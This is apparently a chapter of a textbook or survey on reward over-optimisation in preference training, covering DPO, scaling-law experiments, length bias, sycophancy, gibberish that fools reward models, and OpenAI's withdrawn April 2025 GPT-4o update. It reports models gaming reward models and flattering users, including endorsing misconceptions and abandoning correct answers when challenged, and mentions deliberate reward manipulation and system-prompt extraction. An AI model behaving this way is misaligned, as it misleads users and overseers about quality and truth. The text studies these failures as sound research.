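Many developers now skip the reward model and train the policy directly on comparisons. The best-known method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which starts from the earlier result that the best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each reference probability by e^(r/β) and rescales. Turned around, any policy implies a reward for each response: β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)), plus a constant that is the same for all responses to one prompt. Here β is again the KL coefficient. The constant cancels when two responses are compared, and the implied rewards can go straight into the loss that normally trains a reward model:

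loss = −log σ( β log( π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ) − β log( π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ) )

In the beach trip example, the reference policy writes summaries A and B equally often, and β = 1. A policy that writes B 73% of the time then implies that B's reward is 1 higher than A's. Training on labelled pairs changes those probabilities directly, without sampling new responses.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether methods such as DPO can over-optimise even though they have no separate score to exploit, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained models from the open Pythia family, with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, on about 92,000 human comparisons from the Reddit summarisation task, using seven values of β and three losses. The losses were DPO; IPO, which aims for a fixed gap between the implied rewards of the two responses; and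 SLiC, which stops widening the gap once it reaches a fixed size. GPT-4 Turbo served as the gold standard, comparing each policy's summaries with those in the dataset on 256 held-out posts, with each pair shown in random order.

The win rate rose and then fell with increasing KL divergence under all three losses (DPO, IPO and SLiC). With weak penalties, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs did best within the first quarter of a single pass through the data and then got worse, so the decline doesn't require repeated passes over the same comparisons. The smallest models moved furthest from the reference policy and started to decline almost at once. IPO kept policies closer to the reference, and at 6.9 billion parameters it showed little or no over-optimisation. SLiC behaved much like DPO. IPO's loss shrinks the gap in implicit reward between preferred and rejected responses when it grows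 too large, whereas SLiC's loss only stops widening it.

A win rate from 256 posts has a standard error of about 3 percentage points near 50%, so small differences between neighbouring policies could be due to chance. The evidence is that the same hump appears across losses and sizes. Rafailov and colleagues found similar trends for DPO and SLiC with a different model, Gemma2-2b, on Anthropic's comparisons of assistant responses.

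The reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a curve quadratic in the KL divergence. But a curve quadratic in d, the form used for best-of-n, fitted about as well. The result supports measuring distance by d and expecting win rates to rise to a single peak and then fall, but it doesn't show that the formula's logarithm is correct. Neither curve can hold as d keeps growing, because both fall without limit and a win rate can't go below zero.

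The early decline in these runs has a different cause from the one in PPO. A PPO policy keeps generating new responses for the reward model to score, including some unlike anything in the reward model's training data. A DPO policy trains only on the responses in the dataset, and the loss doesn't directly constrain the probabilities of other responses. Suppose labellers split evenly between responses A and B, and the reference policy gives both the same probability. The loss is lowest when the trained policy also gives A and B equal probability. That loss is the same whether the policy gives each of them 50%, or gives each 10% and puts the other 80% on a third response that no labeller has seen.

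Rafailov and colleagues confirmed this in a toy problem small enough to list every possible sequence of choices. They trained a small network on one comparison between two sequences. Training with each of the three losses moved substantial probability onto sequences outside the data, while the probability of the two compared sequences often fell. The effect varied widely between repeated DPO runs, as expected if many solutions have the same loss.

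Length explains only part of the summarisation models' behaviour. The team measured how much of the variation in each policy's implied rewards could be predicted from summary length alone. The share was much higher for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the larger ones, and higher for policies that had stayed close to the reference. They argue that a model with little capacity, or little freedom to diverge from the reference, relies on the simplest features that distinguish preferred summaries. Correcting for length in the loss changed the relation between divergence and win rate, but the corrected policies still over-optimised, perhaps more than the uncorrected ones.

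For DPO and SLiC, a policy whose implied rewards ranked more pairs correctly was not noticeably more likely to write better summaries. For IPO, the two were weakly related, but only because larger models were better at both ranking and summarising.

### Reward models that answer in words

Developers also use language models as judges that read two responses and write which is better. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) applied the gold-model design to such judges in creative writing. The gold model was Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories in which the story with more votes counted as preferred. It agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. The proxies were smaller Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, that learned from the gold model's labels. Some gave their verdict immediately, and others reasoned in writing first.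 Policy training used an online form of DPO, in which the current policy keeps writing new pairs and the proxy labels them.

The team rated policies on the Elo scale used in chess, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. In one run, the policy and its reasoning judge both had 4 billion parameters. Between training steps 320 and 460, the judge's rating of the policy rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while the gold rating fell from 803 to 502. The two scales come from separate fits, so only the directions are comparable. A fall of 301 points means that the gold model would prefer the earlier policy's story about 85% of the time. Individual ratings fluctuate, but even the gold rating of 577 at step 450 was far below the peak.

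Larger judges again led to better policies. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, replacing a 4-billion-parameter direct-verdict judge with a 14-billion-parameter one raised the peak gold rating by 231 points, so making the judge larger than the policy still helped. The pattern was less regular for reasoning judges, and the 8-billion-parameter judge did slightly better than the 14-billion-parameter one.

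The results for policy size are harder to reconcile with those from 2022. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter policy at about step 320, while the two smaller policies were still near their best when the record ended. Gao and colleagues compared policies at equal divergence rather than equal step counts, so the difference might arise because larger policies reach the same divergence in fewer steps. However, the larger policy in Gao and colleagues' experiments diverged less per step than the smaller one. Raychev and colleagues consider their surviving divergence measurements too uncertain to settle such questions.

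The 2026 experiments differ most clearly from the earlier work on how to choose a reward model. Gao and colleagues had suspected that two reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons would withstand optimisation equally well, whatever their size and training data, and found weak evidence for this. In the 2026 experiments, the reasoning judges were more accurate than the direct-verdict judges at every size, yet policies trained with the direct-verdict judges had the higher peak in seven of eight matched settings. Accuracy was also a poor guide between two versions of one reasoning judge, as a version from partway through its training, with 79.2% accuracy, produced a better policy than a later version with 82.3%.

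Accuracy on a fixed set of stories counts every error equally. In training, an error matters more if that kind of pair comes up often or if the error pushes the policy in a harmful direction, and the pairs change as the policy does. Held-out accuracy can identify a reward model that has learned almost nothing, but among good reward models it may not identify the one that stays most reliable when a policy is optimised against it.

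### Mistakes that the gold model shares

The gold model in all these experiments only approximates human judgement. In the 2022 design it also labelled all the training data, so it could share a bias with the proxies, just as Bai and colleagues' two reward models could share one. If the gold model had wrongly learned to favour long answers, the experiment would count longer answers as an improvement where people would see reward hacking. Such errors make over-optimisation look milder than it is, and make quality appear to peak after more optimisation than it really does. Gao and colleagues list correlation between reward models among the reasons their results might not apply in real settings.

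The gold model could also err in the other direction, by underrating responses that people would accept. It learned from fairly ordinary responses, so its scores for a policy far from the starting point are extrapolations, like the proxy's. Some of the measured decline might reflect these errors. The human judgements of Reddit summaries rose and fell in the same way, so the decline as a whole is very unlikely to be an artefact. But those judgements can't confirm the position of the gold model's peak for InstructGPT prompts, or the values of α and β.

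A riddle from the 2022 experiments shows that the gold model can be wrong. The riddle was what is full of holes but still holds water. Among 10 responses, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", the correct answer, with a gold score of 0.48. Among 100, it was a description of a tornado, which the gold model correctly scored lower, at −0.34. Among 30,000, it was a description of a pothole, which is also wrong but got a gold score of 0.55, higher than the correct answer. One question proves little about the average over many.

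A judge that is shown two responses at a time can also miss faults that appear only across many responses. Raychev and colleagues found that 94% of the stories from one of their direct-verdict runs began with the same line when the run's gold rating was at its peak. The policy and judge in that run had 4 billion parameters each. A person reading a few of the stories in a row would notice the repetition at once, but the gold rating did not reveal it.

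Hand-written rewards show what a gold model may itself be responding to. Kim and Seo (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, trained 7-billion-parameter policies with PPO on simple formulas. Their gold model was StarlingRM-34B, a reward model trained on AI-generated feedback. The first formula rewarded only the number of words. The gold reward rose for the first 1,000 to 1,500 steps and then fell steadily, while the word count kept rising. A word count shares no training data or parameters with the gold model, so this rise and fall doesn't depend on the proxy having learned from gold labels. Earlier work that found length alone to be an effective reward stopped after at most 400 steps, so it may have missed a later decline.

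Kim and Seo then multiplied length by the share of three-word sequences that were not repeats, and by a measure of how closely the response matched the question's topic. For questions with a definite answer, they dropped the reward for length and measured similarity to a reference answer instead. With this formula, the gold reward rose throughout training on both datasets. Long, varied and relevant answers may well be better, but for open-ended questions the formula does not measure whether an answer is true. A policy could therefore raise both its own reward and the gold reward on these questions without becoming more accurate.

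Some designs separate the judge from the proxies more than the original did. Rafailov and colleagues trained on human comparisons and used GPT-4 Turbo only to judge, so its preferences did not affect the training labels. Aouad and colleagues still used the gold model to produce the labels, but their gold model was a 70-billion-parameter reward model based on Llama, while their proxies were based on Qwen3. Using different model families reduces the chance that gold and proxy share tendencies from pretraining, though the proxies still learn any biases in the labels. They tested best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses, and did not train a policy.

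In the creative-writing experiments, the gold model, the proxies and the policies all come from the Qwen3 family, and the gold model gives direct verdicts. Direct-verdict judges may therefore have an apparent advantage partly because they resemble the gold model. Raychev and colleagues raise this possibility and report a check with a second judge, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. It compared stories by the best policies from the two kinds of proxy on 80 pairs, 40 from each of two settings. It preferred the direct-verdict policy's story in 42 pairs (52.5%, with a 95% interval from 42% to 63%). The team call the result inconclusive because the interval includes an even split.

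The second judge's result is still informative about the gold model. In those two settings, the gold ratings put the direct-verdict policies ahead by 135 and 269 points, so they should win about 68% and 83% of comparisons, or about 60 of the 80. The second judge preferred them in only 42. Part of the shortfall may arise because the team picked each policy at its gold peak, where chance inflates the rating, and because the second judge followed different instructions. The rest would mean that the size of the advantage depends on which model is the judge.

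Testing the decline would take far fewer human comparisons than mapping a whole curve. People would only need to compare stories from two versions of the policy whose score fell from 803 to 502, one from step 320 and one from step 460. If the gold model is right, readers should prefer the earlier version in about 85% of comparisons, and a few hundred comparisons would be enough to tell whether they do.

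## What policies exploit, in laboratory models and in a released one

Experiments with gold models show when proxy and gold reward diverge, but rarely show what the policy has started to write. To find out, researchers look for features of a text, such as length or a flattering tone, that raise the proxy reward without improving the response. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) call the use of such features "feature-level exploitation" and consider it the most common form of reward hacking.

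Evidence about a feature of responses can come from the human comparisons, the reward model's scores or the trained policy's outputs, and these don't always agree. A feature may be only slightly more common among preferred responses and still largely determine the reward model's scores. A reward model may give high scores to texts that no policy would write in ordinary training.

### Length

PPO often makes responses longer, and researchers had mostly dismissed this as a side effect of the algorithm. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the rise in reward came from length.

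They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models in three settings. In WebGPT, people had chosen between long answers to open questions. In Stack, upvotes on Stack Exchange decided which of two technical answers counted as preferred. In RLCD, a language model wrote both responses, with a prompt that made one worse, for example by asking for unhelpful output.

The team separated the effect of length from everything else by sorting responses into buckets 20 tokens wide and comparing the average score in each bucket before and after PPO. If 100-token answers score 0 and 200-token answers score 1, both before and after training, and PPO moves the policy from 100 tokens to 200, the reward rises by 1 without a gain in any bucket. The change in length then accounts for the whole rise.

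| Setting | Average tokens before PPO | Average tokens after PPO | Share of reward gain within buckets |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 2% |
| Stack | 203 | 257 | 53% |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 27% |

On WebGPT, the average reward rose by 0.82, but only 0.02 of that came from better scores at the same length. The Stack policy had less to gain from longer answers because its answers were already close to the length limit before PPO.

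PPO lengthened the WebGPT and Stack responses so much that few length buckets contained responses from both before and after training. The team therefore repeated the analysis with a KL coefficient three times as large, which kept the WebGPT answers to 120 tokens on average. Gains within buckets then made up 15% of the total gain on WebGPT, 57% on Stack and 19% on RLCD, so length still accounted for most of the gain on WebGPT and RLCD.

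These figures don't show that the extra length was worthless. A longer answer may contain more information, and the bucket method counts any reward for that information as reward for length. To see what length alone could achieve, Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula:

reward = 1 − | length / target − 1 |

The target length was 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. A 78-token answer on WebGPT gets a reward of 0.5 whatever its content. The table shows how often simulated judges, built from OpenAI models, preferred each method's responses to those of the supervised model on 500 prompts. Average lengths in tokens are in brackets.

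| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO with the length formula | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Length formula, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of 8 supervised responses | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

With 500 prompts, the standard error is about 2 percentage points, so the test can't distinguish the learned reward from the formula. A higher win rate than the supervised model, the usual evidence that RLHF has worked, therefore doesn't show that the reward model learned anything more useful than a preference for longer answers.

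But the judges were responding to more than length. On WebGPT, the policy trained on the formula wrote only 18 tokens more than the supervised model, yet it did better than picking the longest of eight responses, which averaged 141 tokens. Training on length must have changed something else about the answers. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetition and padding, so the policy had to reach the target length by writing more descriptively. The results on WebGPT and RLCD fit this explanation, since responses trained without the penalty were longer but preferred less often. The runs were also short. When Kim and Seo trained on word count for longer, the gold reward rose early and then fell.

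Most of the length bias came from the reward models. The training data favoured longer responses only slightly, with the longer response winning 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, 60% on Stack and 63% on RLCD. But when the reward models scored eight responses to the same prompt, score and length correlated at 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 respectively.

Singhal and colleagues tracked the reward models' confidence in each comparison over several passes through the data. For most comparisons, the gap between the two responses' scores stayed near zero. The longer response had won in most of the comparisons that the reward models learned to predict confidently. When a reward model was confidently wrong, it had nearly always scored the longer response higher. Length is easy to detect, and a small set of easy examples seems to have shaped the scores for everything else.

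The team discarded comparisons until longer responses won no more often than shorter ones. On WebGPT, this removed the correlation between reward and length, but accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, hardly better than guessing, which showed that the reward model had learned little besides length. On RLCD, the correlation remained at 0.62 despite the balancing.

Reward models don't always favour longer responses. In the mathematical reasoning experiments in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026), ordinary reward models gave longer responses markedly lower scores. A developer therefore has to measure the direction of the length bias for each reward model and kind of task.

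### Agreement with the user

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) define sycophancy as seeking human approval in unwanted ways. They tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. In one test, a user responded to the assistant's answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. In another, the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, which reduced accuracy by up to 27%, with the largest drop for Llama 2. When a user attributed a famous poem to the wrong poet, assistants also discussed it under that poet's name, although they could name the right poet if asked.

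All five assistants had trained on human feedback, so these tests alone can't show whether the feedback caused the behaviour. Sharma and colleagues also examined 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness data that Anthropic had collected for its assistant. GPT-4 labelled each pair of responses on 23 features, such as which one was more truthful or closer to the user's beliefs. A logistic regression on these labels correctly predicted people's choices for 71.3% of held-out pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

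Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the features that best predicted which response would win. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to win. No single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points.

Optimisation can turn such a small preference into a large change in behaviour. Suppose two responses differ only in that one agrees with the user, and the agreeing one wins 56% of comparisons. By the Bradley–Terry formula, its score is 0.24 higher. If the reference policy produces both equally often, the best policy under a KL penalty with β = 0.1 produces the agreeing response 92% of the time. Real responses differ in many other ways that can outweigh this advantage. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses such shifts formally for KL-penalised training and best-of-n.

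Sharma and colleagues then tested the reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2, which had learned from human and AI judgements. They collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. The reward model scored a persuasive response that agreed with the user higher than a plain correction in 95% of cases. A correction that also explained the error usually scored higher than the agreeing response, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing response still came out ahead 45% of the time.

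The 95% figure overstates the preference for agreement, because the responses differed in detail and polish as well as in truth. The plain corrections gave no details, while each agreeing response was the best of 4,096 attempts as scored by another reward model. The 45% figure comes from a fairer comparison, but part of it may be due to the reward model being unable to identify the right answer on the hardest misconceptions, since the team ranked difficulty by the probability Claude 2 gave to each misconception being true. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same reward model selected truthful responses more often when the team put a request for truthfulness at the start of the conversation.

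Five crowdworkers without internet access compared each pair of responses, one agreeing with a misconception and the other correcting it with an explanation. They usually preferred the correction, but less often for harder misconceptions. Collecting more labels under the same conditions would therefore not remove the problem, which is consistent with the earlier finding that a policy can learn to persuade evaluators of wrong answers.

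Best-of-n sampling with up to 32 responses reduced two kinds of sycophancy: adopting the user's wrong answer and repeating the user's mistake about a poet. During reinforcement learning, however, Claude 2 became more likely to repeat the mistake and to praise work that the user liked. Some sycophancy was already present when reinforcement learning began.

A further best-of-n experiment suggests that the reward model's main failing was that it didn't remove sycophancy. The team prompted a model to be sycophantic and drew 4,096 responses for each misconception. For the hardest misconceptions, an ideal selector that always preferred truthful responses still chose a sycophantic one about 25% of the time, because no truthful one was available. The Claude 2 reward model chose a sycophantic one about 75% of the time. So for roughly half of the hardest misconceptions, it chose a sycophantic response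 when a truthful one was available.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether models drop a stated answer when the user objects, which is one kind of sycophancy. It covered 13 open checkpoints from five model families, from pretrained models to released ones. The behaviour was largely absent from the pretrained models but present in every checkpoint with further training. Those checkpoints cover supervised fine-tuning as well as preference training, so optimisation against a reward model can't be the only cause.

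When the objection named an alternative answer, most of the further-trained models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. This looks more like a general habit of deferring to objections than a result of uncertainty, because a model that gave way only when it was unsure would keep its firm answers more often.

Results from different studies of sycophancy are hard to combine. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) found five ways of measuring it in the literature, and no research on whether people perceive the responses as sycophantic. A model could improve on one measure, such as keeping its answer when challenged, and still praise poor work.

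### Stock phrases

Some policies repeat a fixed piece of text, as in the over-optimised Reddit summaries that ended in "pls halp" and the creative-writing policy that opened 94% of its stories with the same line. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) lists certain short word sequences and emojis among the patterns that policies exploit, along with length and formatting.

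A reward model could come to overvalue a phrase such as an apology. Refusals often begin with an apology, and people prefer a refusal when the request is dangerous. The reward model could learn to reward the apology instead of the decision to refuse, and the policy could then earn the same reward by apologising in response to a harmless question.

Optimisation can easily favour a stock phrase because using it in every response adds little to the KL divergence. Suppose 5% of the reference policy's responses contain an apology. A policy that always apologises, and otherwise writes just as the reference policy does when it apologises, has a divergence of log 20, or about 3 nats, however long its responses are. With β = 0.1, the KL penalty deducts about 0.3 from the reward. If the reward model adds more than about 0.3 for an apology, always apologising increases the reward that remains after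 the penalty. A KL penalty can therefore keep text fluent and still allow the same phrase in every response.

### Meaningless text, and weaknesses that take a search to find

A reward model can also give high scores to meaningless text. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) used an automated search to find such text for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, an open reward model that ranked first on the public benchmark RewardBench 2. On 100 prompts, GPT-5's reference answers scored 17.5 on average, while gibberish from two versions of the search averaged 33.6 and 43.8. In the stronger version, all 800 gibberish responses scored higher than the GPT-5 answer to the same prompt.

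On the Bradley–Terry scale, a lead of 26 points corresponds to a prediction that people would prefer the gibberish by odds of more than 200 billion to one. The reward model's training data didn't support such a prediction, because it compared ordinary responses. But random token sequences averaged −3.4, and none beat the reference answer, so high-scoring gibberish is rare enough that finding it requires a search.

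*Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (2026) describes a less extreme weakness found by automated search. A reward model scored a response higher with extra spaces between its words, while a language model judge preferred the normal spacing.

PPO can reinforce only what the policy already writes, so a weakness of this kind affects an ordinary policy only if some of its responses exploit it. Some responses are always longer than others, and some agree more with the user, so PPO can reinforce length and agreement from the first batch. A policy that starts with fluent text almost never samples the kind of gibberish that Zhang and colleagues found, so it gets no reward for moving towards it.

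The KL penalty also discourages gibberish. Suppose a gibberish response has 500 tokens, and each token's log-probability is 10 nats higher under the trained policy than under the reference policy. The total is 5,000 nats, so even with β = 0.01 the penalty would deduct 50 points, about twice what the gibberish gains in score. The total for the apology in the earlier example was only 3 nats.

These obstacles can be overcome. The gibberish search ran without a KL penalty and was not limited to natural language. In the tone experiment with GPT-2, ordinary training without a penalty also ended in gibberish, although the reward came from a much simpler classifier. A developer who trains on a learned reward without the penalty loses much of this protection.

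To show that a reward model's weakness matters in ordinary training, researchers need to train a policy against the model and count how often the feature appears. Singhal and colleagues did this for length, and Sharma and colleagues did it for sycophancy, with mixed results. The stock phrases in the Reddit summaries and the stories were already observed in the output of trained policies.

Researchers have found many other biases by testing reward models alone, without training a policy against them. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues tested five high-quality reward models and found that problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence persisted despite earlier work on them. They also found biases towards the styles of particular models and biases related to the order of answers. Such tests identify what a policy might exploit, but not how much a policy will exploit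 it in a given training run.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case in a released model is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI began releasing it on 24 April 2025, finished the next day and started to withdraw it on 28 April. The company published two accounts, a short one on 29 April and a longer one on 2 May.

Users reported that the model praised almost any idea, and VentureBeat (2025) described it as supporting even delusions and destructive plans. OpenAI acknowledges in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

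In the first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI explains that it meant the update to make the model's default personality more intuitive and effective, but focused too much on short-term feedback and not enough on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The responses became "overly supportive but disingenuous".

According to the second account, OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals at once, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The relative weights of these signals shape the model's behaviour. The April update combined several changes, including new uses of user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had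 been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it can favour agreeable responses.

An invented example shows how a modest change in weights could have a large effect. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid response 1 point higher than a flattering one, while user feedback scores the flattering response 2 points higher. If user feedback has 30% of the weight, the candid response leads by 0.1. If it has 40%, the flattering response leads by 0.2. If the reference policy produces both equally often, the best policy at β = 0.1 produces the candid response 73% of the time with user feedback weighted at 30%, and 12% of the time with it weighted at 40%.

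Before release, OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update, which ran the model on prepared sets of prompts, generally looked good. The small number of users who received the new model in an A/B test also seemed to like it. Some expert testers who talked to the model were concerned about changes in its tone and style, and some reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they didn't name sycophancy as a problem. No evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI weighed the testers' impressions against the favourable results and released the update.

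The A/B test was weaker evidence than it may have seemed, because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the same kind of signal that the update had added to the reward. A model trained to earn more approval should do well on a test of approval, whether or not its responses are better. Ziegler and colleagues had seen the same problem when the labellers whose judgements had trained a summarisation policy also evaluated it.

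By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, and this change reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began fully restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then announced that problems with behaviour, including hallucination, deception and personality, could now block a launch even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results are good. It also promised to add sycophancy evaluations, give more weight to expert testing, let some users volunteer to try certain updates early, and announce even minor updates and their known limitations. In its first account, it had promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction when using feedback.

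### What the GPT-4o case can prove

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that had done well in offline evaluations and pleased test users, but withdrew it within days. Good results in such tests therefore don't guarantee that a model is ready for release. A developer's written intentions don't settle what a model learns, either. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI's published specification for model behaviour already had an entire section against sycophancy.

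The case can't show which change was responsible. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and writes that the changes "may have played a part". To test that explanation, it would have to retrain the model with one change removed (an ablation) and measure the sycophancy of the result. OpenAI suspects that the changes acted in combination, so removing them one at a time might not be enough. Testing every combination of the three changes would mean training eight versions, with repeat runs to account for chance differences. OpenAI has published no such experiment in either account.

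The system prompt is another possible factor. Fortune reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the prompts from before and after the rollback and found differences that could explain the flattery. But OpenAI had changed the prompt on Sunday night to reduce the sycophancy, so such differences are weak evidence about the cause. A prompt can also suppress a tendency that training created, so the success of that change doesn't show that the earlier prompt caused the flattery.

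The case also does not demonstrate over-optimisation in the strict sense. OpenAI published no curve of reward against quality, and it attributed the behaviour to a change in the reward rather than to longer training on the same one. The case better fits the broader definition of reward hacking because, if OpenAI's explanation is right, the model earned approval through behaviour that the reward was not supposed to encourage.

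OpenAI's models later developed a less harmful habit. Starting with GPT-5.1, they increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. Gizmodo reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after that model's launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, and that the references became more common still with GPT-5.4 in March 2026. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces the habit to a more specific source, the training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, in which the company had unknowingly given especially high rewards to such metaphors.

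The source is easier to locate here than in the GPT-4o case. The Decoder reports that the Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so a Nerdy response contained on average about 78 times as many mentions as other responses. OpenAI also found the preference in the reward signal itself. This is more direct evidence that the reward was responsible, because the personality's system prompt, which asked for "playful use of language", could also have contributed to the difference in mentions. A feedback loop in training then spread the habit to responses outside the Nerdy personality, where neither that prompt nor that reward was meant to apply. OpenAI withdrew the personality in March and removed the faulty reward.

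## Theory of why the reward and the goal come apart

Every proxy reward contains some error, yet optimising it usually helps at first. The gold reward later levels off or falls, depending on how large the errors can get, whether they are more common among poor responses, and whether they grow as the policy moves away from the text the reward model was trained on.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

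In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that statistical regularities tend to collapse once somebody uses them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens, which often occur together.

In regressional Goodhart, selecting for high scores also selects for errors that raise the score. Suppose a reward model learned from a limited number of comparisons, so its score for a response is the response's quality plus some random error. The top scorer among 100 responses is then probably better than average, but its score probably overstates its quality.

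In extremal Goodhart, optimisation leads to a region where the proxy and the goal are no longer related in the same way. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained on data in which longer answers were always better. The model may learn that longer is better without limit, and a policy can then write answers longer than any in the data, where extra length no longer helps. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two versions of this effect. In one, the proxy is a simplification that was good enough in the observed range, like a straight line fitted to a short piece of a curve. In the other, the relationship itself changes at some point, as when the wind exceeds what a gauge can measure and the readings become too low.

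In causal Goodhart, the proxy and the goal are correlated, but raising the proxy doesn't raise the goal. Informative answers tend to be longer and better, so a reward model may learn to reward length. A policy can then gain reward by adding words without adding information, which doesn't improve its answers. Unlike the extremal case, this can happen with answers of ordinary length.

In adversarial Goodhart, another agent with its own goals takes the metric into account when acting. A policy that deliberately manipulated its reward model would be an example. Gao and colleagues thought the GPT-3 policies in their 2022 experiments were not capable of this, and they warn that their formulas may not hold for policies that are. Labellers can also produce the effect. If they earn a fixed sum per comparison, they have a reason to judge quickly, and the reward model then learns their shortcuts. Manheim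 and Garrabrant call such results of a badly designed incentive "cobra effects", after a story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

### Why luck alone can't make the gold reward fall

Gao and colleagues give a formula for the regressional case. Let X be the gold reward and Z the reward model's error, so that the proxy reward is X + Z. If X and Z are independent and both follow normal distributions, a response's expected gold reward, given its proxy score, is:

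expected gold = average gold + (proxy − average proxy) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If signal and noise have equal variance, a response that scores 2 points above the mean is expected to be 1 point better than the mean, so half of the proxy gain is real. The real share is 80% if the noise has a quarter of the signal's variance, and 25% if it has three times the signal's variance.

Because the fraction is always positive and doesn't depend on the score, a higher proxy score always means a higher expected gold reward. Regressional Goodhart makes the gold reward rise more slowly than the proxy, but can't make it fall. Gao and colleagues apply this to their fitted formulas, in which the gold reward starts with a slope of roughly α. They interpret the difference between that slope and the proxy reward's steeper slope as the amount of regressional Goodhart.

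*Embedded Agency* (2019) says that regressional Goodhart seems the easiest kind to beat, because Bayes' rule corrects for it. In the example with equal variances, the correction halves each score's distance from the average. This predicts quality better but leaves the order of the scores unchanged, so best-of-n still returns the same response. The correction would change the choice only if the errors were larger for some responses than for others and the developer knew which.

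Since the measured gold reward did fall, either the errors break the formula's assumptions or another kind of Goodhart effect is present. Gao and colleagues expect the main cause to be extremal Goodhart, in which the policy's responses drift out of the reward model's training distribution. To see how this produces a peak, suppose an answer of L hundred words has quality 4L − L², and a reward model trained on answers of about 100 words has learned the local trend of 2 points per extra hundred words.

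| Length in words | Proxy reward | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 3 |
| 200 | 5 | 4 |
| 300 | 7 | 3 |
| 400 | 9 | 0 |

The evidence for this explanation is indirect. Gao and colleagues expect causal Goodhart to look much like regressional Goodhart in their data, and they rule out adversarial Goodhart, which leaves extremal Goodhart. The explanation also fits their finding that the decline was gentler with larger reward models, which may extrapolate better. But they did not test whether the reward models' errors grew on unfamiliar responses, and errors that aren't normal or independent could also produce a decline.

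### The best policy under a KL penalty

If the trouble comes from unfamiliar responses, a penalty on moving away from the reference policy should help. How much it can help depends on the policy that maximises the penalised reward, which earlier sections used without proof. For a single prompt, training maximises:

average over y drawn from π of [ r(y) − β log( π(y) / π₀(y) ) ]

Define a new policy by multiplying each reference probability by e^(r/β) and rescaling:

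π*(y) = π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the average of e^(r/β) over the reference policy's responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of π*:

r(y) = β log( π*(y) / π₀(y) ) + β log Z

Substituting this into the objective cancels π₀ and leaves:

objective = β log Z − β KL(π, π*)

The first part is the same for every policy. The divergence in the second part is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* maximises the objective, and the maximum value is β log Z.

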